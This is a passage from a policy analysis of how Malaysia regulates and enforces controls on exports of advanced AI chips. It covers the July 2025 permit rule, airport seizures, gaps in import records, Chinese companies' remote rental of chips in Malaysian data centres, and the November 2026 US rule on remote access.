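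If MITI grants a single-use permit and the server leaves on 15 September, the seller has until mid-November to submit the delivery verification statement and must keep its records until at least the end of 2032. The statement can confirm that the server arrived in Indonesia, but not that it stayed there. If the buyer sends the server on to China a month later, doing so may break US law, but the Malaysian permit system would not normally detect it.

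A dishonest seller could avoid the process by exporting the server as ordinary computer equipment. MITI would have no notice of the sale and no register showing that the server was supposed to be in Johor. Officers would have to find it at the port or notice later that it was missing from the data centre.

### What the rule leaves out

Malaysia requires a permit only when chips leave the country or pass through it. Physical diversion happens at this stage, but by then several companies may have owned the chips, and officers have no import register to check an exporter's account against.

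Sales inside Malaysia are a related gap. If the company in the example first sold the server to another Malaysian company, it would have no duty to ask about the new owner's plans. The new owner would be responsible for any later export.

The rule also does not cover remote access. The Act treats the electronic transfer of controlled technology to another country as an export, but the directive covers only hardware, so renting out remote use of the chips to Chinese companies needs no Strategic Trade Permit.

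A broker in Kuala Lumpur can also arrange a shipment from Taiwan to China that never enters Malaysia. The brokering rules in Malaysia's 2010 bill apply only to items on the Strategic Items List, and only where there is a known or suspected link to a restricted activity.

### Pressure from Washington

MITI made its announcement ten days after Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration planned to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The restrictions were still in draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). Officials wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through intermediaries in the two countries, and planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.

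Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that the draft would have allowed companies based in the United States and friendly countries to keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand for a few months without a licence. It also included exemptions for supply chains, because many chip companies package their products in South-east Asia. It did not address security conditions for US chips in overseas data centres. Trade data showed that chip shipments to Malaysia had surged in recent months, even though Malaysian officials had promised to scrutinise imports.

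Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) linked MITI's decision to the reported draft. The timing makes this plausible, and the ministry's announcement warned companies to respect international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions". But MITI had already invited companies to a consultation on proposed amendments to the Act in January 2025, six months before the draft became public.

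Malaysia was also negotiating with the United States over tariffs. On 7 July 2025 President Trump had announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods from 1 August, which the United States later reduced to 19%. A permit requirement was an easy concession to offer during those talks, since MITI could introduce it without a new law and without turning away any imports. Neither government has said the requirement was part of a deal.

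BIS did not adopt the draft in 2025, and it did not require licences for Malaysia until November 2026. It is unclear whether the permit rule contributed to the delay.

### Export controls in the October 2025 trade agreement

Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement containing a much broader commitment in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls or "backfill" them by supplying what American companies may not.

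This was a large change from February, when the government had committed only to multilateral controls. It is the opposite of Singapore's policy. Malaysia also agreed to cooperate in restricting its citizens' and companies' dealings with parties on the US Entity List.

The United States committed to less in return. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" take this into account when it applies its export controls, but the article does not guarantee Malaysia a supply of chips.

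The permit rule would probably not be enough to meet Malaysia's obligation. Section 12 applies only when the buyer has a link to weapons, while US controls cover commercial sales to Chinese companies with or without one. To align fully with the US controls, Malaysia would also have to cover the H20 and sales within Malaysia to companies with a Chinese parent.

Article 2.1 of the agreement could also make monitoring harder, because it bars Malaysia from using import licences in a way that restricts American goods. Malaysia should still be able to keep a simple register of incoming chips, but letting officials refuse imports would be harder to justify. The restriction might not apply to processors made in Taiwan, if they do not count as American goods under the agreement.

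MITI defended the deal in November 2025 as a response to unilateral tariffs and said it fully safeguarded Malaysia's policy autonomy, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). The export-control article leaves Malaysia to act "through its domestic regulatory process", but Washington would decide which controls Malaysia had to match, so the government would have more choice over method than over policy.

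The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by July 2026, when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult MPs before any decision (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). There is no sign that it has taken effect since.

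Malaysia also has less reason to ratify it than in 2025. The US Supreme Court has ruled Trump's sweeping global tariffs illegal (The Star's *Trump’s new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup* (2026)), so Washington can no longer offer relief from them in return. It has turned to other trade laws. On 1 December 2026 Johari said a proposed 18% tariff over excess production capacity would come on top of an existing 10% tariff over forced labour, for a total of 28% (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)).

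Malaysia is seeking a 19% ceiling on US tariffs in talks that run until March 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). It could again offer stricter chip controls.

### Still not on the Strategic Items List

MITI had not added the chips to the list by late October 2026, more than 15 months after it announced the review. The latest amendment shown in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. The ministry revised the directive in December 2025 but still classed the chips as unlisted, as did Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization in July 2026. None of the notices that MITI published up to October 2026 added the chips.

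If the chips were listed, every exporter would need a permit, whether or not the shipment was suspicious, and prosecutors would no longer have to connect it to weapons of mass destruction. The minister can list the chips with an order in the official gazette, without waiting for parliament to amend the Act.

Malaysia may have hesitated to list the chips because the American thresholds do not come from the multilateral regimes it has traditionally followed, or because a permanent control would burden its large chip-packaging industry. MITI has not given a reason. Listing the chips would still not cover imports, domestic sales or remote access, which would need separate rules.

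## How Malaysia investigates and enforces its controls

Malaysia started investigating suspect AI servers four months before it had a permit rule for them. On 3 March 2025, Singapore's government said the servers in its fraud case had gone to Malaysia. MITI replied the next day that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law and working with Singapore and the United States, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia, US, Singapore to address trade involving US-sanctioned chips* (2025). But it described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions and only advised companies to be mindful of other countries' export restrictions.

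That position limited the inquiry from the start. Even if officers had traced the servers to China, they would have needed something more to establish an offence under Malaysian law, such as a false customs declaration, a product on the Strategic Items List or a known link to weapons of mass destruction.

### The servers from Singapore

Investigations found no evidence that the chips in these servers had reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them, according to Harapan Daily's *Regulations on semiconductors to be tightened, says Tengku Zafrul Aziz*. Zafrul, the trade minister at the time, said US authorities believed the chips had passed through Malaysia to China.

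The missing servers do not prove diversion, because a country with no register of imported chips would struggle to show that a server had arrived, even if it was running in the right building. But officers can visit a named buyer and count its machines, so the missing servers needed an explanation. Malaysian officials do not seem to have given one since.

Zafrul stressed that many companies handle a chip on its way to a data centre, including chipmakers, distributors and server makers. "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not," he said in March, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025).

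In June 2025 MITI was also checking reports that a Chinese company had used servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia to develop AI. The ministry promised to "always act firmly" against companies that broke trade rules (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That result is weak evidence about diversion, because a company that uses chips inside Malaysia has not sent them out of the country.

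On 15 July, the day after MITI introduced the permit requirement, Zafrul said of evidence of smuggling, "So far, we have not found any" (The Vibes, *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). He said the investigation would continue and that he had asked the United States and large companies in the industry to cooperate. Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reported a weaker claim, that Malaysia had found no evidence of "large-scale" smuggling.

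The weaker claim is easier to defend, but even that fits poorly with the March finding. If Zafrul meant that nobody had broken Malaysian law, his claim is compatible with the finding, but Washington could not learn from his answer whether the chips had gone to China.

### The police investigation

Police opened a wider investigation in April 2025, after US allegations that companies had illicitly bought AI chips and diverted them through Malaysia. On 14 November 2026, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told reporters that police were investigating whether Malaysia was serving as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved, The Straits Times reported.

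MITI leads the work through a committee under the Strategic Trade Act. The police, customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator also take part. The central bank and tax authority could be especially useful for finding proxies, because a small company's sudden payment of US$100 million for servers would appear in its bank records, and probably in its tax returns, even if every customs form were false.

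Nineteen months after the investigation began, Saifuddin did not say whether the evidence supported the allegations. He called the case "very complex" and said police had kept MITI informed of their progress.

The law may explain part of the delay. Police are using the Strategic Trade Act, but many of the suspect shipments came before MITI's July 2025 directive, so investigators would usually have to show a known or suspected link to weapons.

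### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived from an Asian country under a single air waybill, the transport document for air freight. This account comes from *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Malaysian press reports.

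Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, announced the seizure on 28 October. She said the shippers had falsely declared the servers as electronic components and planned to send them to another Asian country without the required permit. Customs valued them at RM49.5 million, or about US$12.2 million. She would not name the country of origin or the destination, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). China is an obvious possibility for the destination.

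Officers called in a Malaysian company that had helped arrange the shipment, but had made no arrests by the time of the announcement. It is unclear why they chose that warehouse. A tip-off would suggest someone inside the trade was talking to the authorities, while a routine check would be better evidence of customs' own ability to spot suspicious cargo.

Aspalila linked the shipment to a syndicate behind at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). In another of those cases, which was very similar, officers at the same airport found 72 servers on 5 June that the shippers had declared as computer components and intended to send on to another Asian country. Customs valued them at RM52.9 million including duties and taxes. The October and June seizures total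 about RM102 million, so the remaining cases were probably small.

Customs is pursuing the June case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all control, and had detained one suspect by late June, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). Press accounts of the announcement about the October case mention a missing trade permit but don't name the law. The missing permit also suggests section 12, especially if the same syndicate was responsible for both cases.

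If so, both cases could test the disputed scope of section 12. The false descriptions suggest that the shippers knew they had something to hide, but not that they suspected a weapons programme. Whether or not they did, a false declaration may be an offence under customs law.

Customs has not identified the chips, but the October servers may well have contained newer Blackwell chips. They were valued at about US$407,000 each, while Megaspeed's records show prices of around US$245,000 for H100 and H200 servers. The June servers were valued at only about US$180,000 each, which could reflect older chips, fewer chips per server or an understated value.

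If each server held eight chips, the two shipments contained 816 chips. That is about two days' supply at the rate CNAS estimated for smuggling into China in 2024. The seizures are good evidence that smugglers use the airport, but they would have made little difference to the total number of chips smuggled unless they also deterred other shipments.

Neither cargo was meant to stay in Malaysia. The servers were passing through a free trade zone, and nothing made public connects them with a Malaysian data centre. Officers have shown that they can catch some transit cargo, but there is no public evidence yet that they can detect a server leaving a data centre in Johor, which is Washington's concern in the Megaspeed case.

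### How many exporters ask for permits?

Seizures reveal only people who avoided the permit system. Figures for applications, approvals and refusals would help show whether legitimate exporters use the system and how strictly MITI examines their applications. In its July 2026 notification to the WTO, Malaysia classed the permit requirement as "non-automatic" licensing, meaning approval is not a formality, but it gave no such figures.

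A small number of applications would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few data centres want to export chips they have only just installed, that exporters have decided section 12 does not apply to them, or that they have shipped chips without telling anyone. MITI cannot tell these apart because it does not know how many chips are in the country.

### Who imports the chips

Johari Abdul Ghani, Zafrul's successor as trade minister, asked the United States to identify the companies and data-centre operators that import Nvidia processors and other advanced AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament on 1 December 2026. Malaysia would enter the importers in its own registry and monitor whether the equipment later left the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026).

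Malaysia has few records because its own rules do not require an import licence for AI chips or disclosure of a data centre's end users. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari asked how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the new US restrictions without knowing who the importers were.

Johari's description was a little too bleak, because several organisations hold part of the information.

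| Record | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Import declarations | Malaysian customs | Product codes do not separate AI servers from other computers |
| Data-centre approvals | The Malaysian government | Approval of a project does not show which chips its tenants install |
| Electricity supply | Tenaga, the national utility | Power use indicates the size of a site, not its equipment |
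| Sales records | Nvidia and server makers | The buyer may be a distributor or a front company |
| US licence applications | BIS | Ordinary sales to Malaysia before 19 November 2026 needed no licence |

Customs could start by searching its import declarations for unusually expensive computers and asking the importers what they are, because an AI server costs far more than an ordinary one. This would miss servers declared with false descriptions or values, but most legitimate buyers have no reason to lie about an import that needs no licence.

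A list from Washington might also be less complete than Johari hopes because of the gap in US licensing records. Nvidia and the server makers know more about earlier deliveries, but the company they invoiced may not be the one that has the chips now.

A registry of importers would be useful for tracking servers that enter Malaysia openly and disappear later. If a data centre had registered 1,000 servers and officers found 600, the operator would have to explain the missing 400. Officers would still need to inspect the site and update the registry when one Malaysian company sold servers to another. The registry would not have helped with the cargo seized at the airport, because transit cargo has no Malaysian importer.

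### The review of past shipments and a proposed law

On 19 November 2026, the day the new US rule took effect, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of chips that had entered Malaysia or passed through it. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that local authorities would establish whether anyone had re-exported the chips and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law.

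A shipment that predates the permit rule could have broken US export controls without breaking Malaysian law. Counting only breaches of Malaysian law would therefore leave out many of the cases that matter most to the United States.

The review also needs a record of what arrived, so it faces the same difficulty as Johari's registry.

A new law could fill some of these gaps. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, AsiaOne reported. At that stage there was no bill, and the law's contents were not settled.

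To fix the problems investigators have met so far, the law would have to make operators declare their chips, report sales within Malaysia and open their sites to inspection. Rules on customers would be more contentious, because many data centres serve Chinese companies.

### Too little information or too little will

The more charitable explanation for this record is that Malaysia lacked information and legal power. It had no obligation to enforce American controls, and until July 2025 it had no rule specific to AI chips. Foreign companies held the best sales records, and Singapore's police had similar trouble getting evidence from abroad. Malaysia asked for American help in July 2025 and again in December 2026.

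The airport seizures support this view. Once officers had a permit requirement to enforce, they used it to seize valuable servers that were only passing through and that Malaysia could have ignored.

The other explanation is that the government did not want to investigate too closely while investment was growing. It had a motive. According to Harapan Daily, Johor attracted more than US$25 billion of data-centre investment in about 18 months, from companies including Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In July 2025, when Zafrul reported finding no evidence of smuggling, he suggested that Malaysia had raised "red flags" because it was becoming a dominant player in the industry.

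A motive is weak evidence by itself, and no official is on record as having held back an inquiry to protect investors. The timing is stronger evidence. The United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips in March 2025, and Zafrul formed a task force, but twenty months later his successor told parliament that the government did not know who the importers were. Malaysia could have made importers register without American permission, and a register would not have stopped anyone from building a data centre.

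The government has acted quickly under pressure from Washington. The permit requirement followed soon after reports of a draft US restriction, and MITI's checks on Speedmatrix came as the Megaspeed affair grew. By contrast, MITI had still not added AI chips to the Strategic Items List 15 months into its review of the list.

Malaysia may also have more power over data centres than Johari's complaint implies. The News International reports that the government ordered the operators of all 117 approved projects not to host or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliates, although the article also calls this a request. If the government can give such an order, it could presumably order the operators to list their chips.

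Malaysia probably failed to trace the Singapore servers in early 2025 because it lacked information and legal power. That does not explain well why records were still missing at the end of 2026, since the government had by then known about the problem for well over a year and had done little to collect them. Most likely, tracking chips was a low priority until the problem threatened Malaysia's own supply. This would have helped smugglers, though it is not the same as deliberately protecting them.

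The government has since gained more reason to enforce its controls. Malaysian data centres now need US licences for advanced chips, so if enforcement is weak, Malaysia could lose the investment it was trying to attract. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce its export laws to protect RM233 billion of semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing.

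Johari has been similarly cautious about the new American rules. In mid-November he said he was seeking official details from Washington, including on services to third parties, and would inform the 117 projects once he had them, according to Malaysiakini. He could ask those projects now which chips they have, without waiting for Washington's answer or its list of importers.

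## Chinese companies' use of chips inside Malaysian data centres

A company in Beijing can remotely train an AI model on servers in Johor that a Malaysian company bought lawfully. Malaysia therefore could not identify who uses the chips even from a complete list of importers. Until November 2026, neither Malaysian nor US law did much to limit this remote access.

Chinese companies use chips in Malaysian data centres as they would any other cloud service. The customer signs a contract for a number of chips, receives login details and copies its training data to the data centre. Its engineers can start and monitor the training run from their own office. When it finishes, they can download the model's weights, often a few hundred gigabytes, and run the model on whatever chips they have in China. They can also leave the model in Johor and send it questions from China.

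An inspector could notice smuggling because servers would be missing from the data centre, but the same check would not reveal remote access, since every server stays where the paperwork says it is.

### Hard drives in suitcases

In the best-known case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese company that the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to take the finished model home.

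Flying the data was probably quicker than sending it over the internet, since 80 terabytes would take about 74 days to send at 100 megabits a second. Flying also avoided a very large online transfer that someone might have noticed.

The newspaper reported that the company first rented the servers through a Singapore subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent because the data centre wanted a local customer. Someone who checked only the name on the contract would have seen a Malaysian business.

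This is one press report about an unnamed company, and nobody has announced charges over it.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or about 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would be enough for 500,000 of them, but the real number must be much lower because the estimate covers computing of all kinds, including ordinary storage, online shopping and video. If AI chips used only a fifth of that power, Chinese customers would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 660,000 H100 equivalents, so chips rented in Malaysia could plausibly be a sizeable addition.

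Better information is hard to get because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Even investors struggle to identify them. Teoh reports that YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November 2026, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

In one arrangement, a Chinese group pays a cloud company, which owns the servers and leases space for them from a data-centre operator. The records of Megaspeed's dealings with Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, are the most detailed public account of such an arrangement. Other Chinese companies have invested in sites directly. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Chinese internet companies have been building data centres in South-east Asia over the past two years. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país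 improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, a Portuguese version of a *New York Times* article, report that American and Chinese technology giants are both investing billions of dollars in Malaysia.

If a Chinese company owns a building in Johor, and a Malaysian tenant installs chips there and rents them to the company, the company does not become the owner of the chips, though a court might look closely at such a deal.

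Planned capacity may depend on Chinese customers as much as existing capacity does. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had signed large electricity contracts in advance, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The manager thought the new US rules might prevent up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia from ever being built. The manager is a single anonymous source, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also described projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed.

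### Nvidia's 49% limit

Nvidia tried to reduce its partners' dependence on Chinese customers before the US government acted. According to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), the company more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips in July 2026 and tightened vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

By November Nvidia was also telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, which would leave at most 49% for Chinese ones. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and Stan (2026) summarises it in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Teoh calls the limit a requirement and adds that partners must give Nvidia some information about their customers. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), however, reports that Nvidia gave the guidance verbally, that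 it covers new contracts and that it may not be mandatory.

The limit is a share of each partner's business, so a partner that doubled its number of chips could double what it rented to Chinese companies. The limit might also have little effect on a country where Chinese customers already use about half the capacity, although individual operators with mostly Chinese customers would have to find other customers. Some Asian operators warned that this would be commercially difficult.

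### Why US law treated renting differently from buying

US export law mainly regulates transfers. A seller may need a licence to send a chip, software or controlled technical information to someone abroad, but a customer who logs in to a server receives none of these.

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS applied similar reasoning to software and did not treat remote use as an export if the user could not download the program or obtain its code.

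These opinions predate the present controls by many years. In 2009, few people expected that a customer could rent enough computing power by the hour to build something the US government would want to keep from a rival. The 2022 controls restricted the chips because of what they could compute, but under the older opinions, the computing remained unrestricted.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, closed only part of this gap. Its headquarters provision applied to chips supplied to Chinese-owned companies. BIS recognised that Chinese companies might rent chips instead and asked for comments on the problem, but it did not require a licence for ordinary rental.

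In 2024, a Chinese company that wanted to train a model on 1,000 H100s in Johor could have its Malaysian subsidiary rent them from a Malaysian-owned cloud company without anyone needing a US licence. If the subsidiary bought the chips instead, the supplier needed a licence and would probably have been refused one. Either arrangement would have produced the same model, with the same value to the company in Beijing.

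US law could still apply to rented chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train AI for a Chinese customer's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier would rarely know that, and the warning did little to restrict a company building a commercial chatbot.

BIS's January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China required licence applicants to list remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, according to the Federal Register. The requirement applied only where the exporter already needed a licence, so it did not affect a Malaysian cloud company that could still buy H200s without one.

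### The guidance of 31 May 2026

For about a year, exporters could not be sure that the headquarters requirement for buying the most powerful chips was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved it into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not clearly explain what would happen to the older headquarters requirement.

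An exporter could argue that the headquarters requirement now existed only in a provision that BIS had promised not to enforce. The counterargument was that BIS had dropped only what it had added in January 2025, and the requirement was more than a year older.

BIS adopted the second reading on 31 May 2026. Its non-enforcement policy covered only sales that did not involve companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

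The guidance was more lenient about chips that had already arrived. It did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing them, at least "until further notice". This avoided shutting down working data centres over a point that BIS itself had left unclear. It also meant that a Chinese-owned operator that had bought chips during the confusion could probably keep using them for the time being.

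The guidance changed little for a Malaysian-owned cloud company with Chinese customers, because it concerned the companies that receive chips. The 2009 and 2014 opinions still applied to companies that rent them.

Lawyers also disagree about whether all of that earlier rental was lawful. Wiley says US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access before the November 2026 rule. But BIS commented in the new rule on the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those comments "significant but contestable".

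The dispute could depend on whom a cloud company bought its chips for. BIS says the existing requirement covers chips exported "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A cloud company that buys general stock and rents some of it to a Chinese customer seems to fall outside that description. A company that orders particular servers because a Chinese customer has paid for them in advance has a weaker case, which is why the Apex deposits matter. On the other hand, BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and it would have had less reason to extend them if they already covered rental.

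### The control in section 744.24

In August 2026 the US government was considering limits on remote use (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). The limits came in the November 2026 rule, which adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, an arrangement that one specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

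The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules said artificial intelligence, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that the new term follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what someone will do with the item. BIS requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, but it still does not require one for logging in. The rule therefore regulates the movement of goods, the usual subject of export law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was meant to give BIS explicit power over remote access.

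The supplier needs a licence if, at the time of the sale, it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to such a data centre. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a server maker cannot safely ignore a buyer's press release about a large contract with a Chinese company. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to check who directly and indirectly owns their customers. They would have to identify who is behind an offshore parent like the one in the hard-drive case.

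The control applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It also covers companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. BIS uses the word "aggregate", and Morrison Foerster's account suggests that the computing power provided to these customers is added together. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups using 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, though none would alone.

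When applying the threshold, BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings. This could affect ordinary cloud companies, which often connect their sites for reliability. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

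The control covers chips going to a data centre that exceeds the threshold, and its wording does not seem limited to chips that Chinese customers will use. An operator with a large Chinese customer might therefore need a licence for servers meant for a Malaysian bank in the same building.

A cloud company might buy chips for European customers and, a year later, rent them to a Chinese one. If this takes its Chinese business over the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a US licence, even if it is a Malaysian company that had no part in the original sale.

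The control also has no *de minimis* exception, which under other US rules can exempt a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value is American. Building a covered chip into a Malaysian server therefore does not avoid the control.

Section 744.24 applies worldwide, including to American companies abroad. The November rule exempts American-owned companies, on certain conditions, from its separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but not from section 744.24. An American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence if it rents enough chips to Chinese customers. Section 744.24 does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are never exported.

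### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies under the 12 million TPP limit, because each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which would use a little over one megawatt. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips, or roughly 42 servers.

The table applies the threshold to some larger arrangements. It assumes eight chips in each server, and 1.4 kilowatts for each H100.

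| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Number of chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 servers in the hard-drive case, if they held H100s | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| 49% of a 20-megawatt data centre full of H100s | 7,000 | 111 million | 9 |
| The 2,248 modules in one of Apex's agreements, if they were H200 servers | 17,984 | 285 million | 24 |

The threshold is low compared with these. An operator at Nvidia's 49% limit would still need a US licence unless its fleet was smaller than about 1,550 H100s. Nvidia's limit is a share of sales, while the government's is a fixed amount of computing power, 12 million TPP, which will be a shrinking part of a typical data centre as chips improve.

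But 757 H100s can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links between chips. On 757 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level that BIS considered dangerous in January 2025. The threshold therefore lets a company train a good model by the standards of 2024 if it can wait several months, but not a model that needs computing power on the scale of today's largest training runs.

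A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and use them for separate experiments or to serve finished models to customers. Combining them for one training run would be technically difficult, and networking the sites closely enough to do it might turn them into linked data centres.

### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS gives online shops and social media companies as examples and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

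This matters in Malaysia, where ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is a large investor. Alibaba, as an online retailer, could also have legitimate uses for the exception. Industry sources told Mustaffa the rule would have an uneven effect because Malaysian data centres also host computing for social media and e-commerce.

The exception depends on what the chips do, and the same chip can select videos or train a language model. Switching from recommendation to training would be a change of use that requires a licence once the total passes the threshold, but an operator would have to notice it. Large training runs look different from the outside because they keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while recommendation traffic rises and falls with the number of people using an app. The difference would be less clear for a smaller run or if the customer did both kinds of work on the same cluster.

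### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The wording requires them to have the licence by then, so an operator could miss the deadline while its application is still pending. The public comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the terms first.

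Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual because the chips are already in Malaysia, so BIS has no new shipment to stop. It can instead threaten to restrict the operator's next order. That is a serious threat in an industry that replaces its chips every few years, though less so for a company that already has all the servers it wants.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so investors have to plan without knowing whether it will turn rental into a supervised business or largely end it. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply, could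 have trouble getting finance.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

The case for allowing rental is that a chip in Johor is easier to control than one in Shenzhen. Its owner has a contract with the user, can see how many chips the user runs and for how long, and can cut off access in minutes. The owner also wants to buy more American chips, which gives the US government influence that it lacks over the owner of a smuggled rack in Shanghai. Malaysiakini, for example, attributes DayOne's break with Speedmatrix to the American blacklisting.

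Rental may also reduce smuggling, because a Chinese company that can lawfully use a thousand Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to pay a dealer twice the normal price for them. Smuggling may increase when rental becomes harder. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to US$2.8 million as Nvidia tightened rental limits. Other shortages could also have raised the price, so this evidence is only suggestive.

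Another argument is that money from Chinese renters pays for American chips and gives Chinese engineers a reason to keep writing software for them. If those customers had to use Huawei's chips instead, they would help a Chinese competitor improve.

BIS argues that it restricts advanced chips because of the computing power they provide, and that renting them provides the same power. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. In the rule, BIS warns that Chinese companies could use advanced models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

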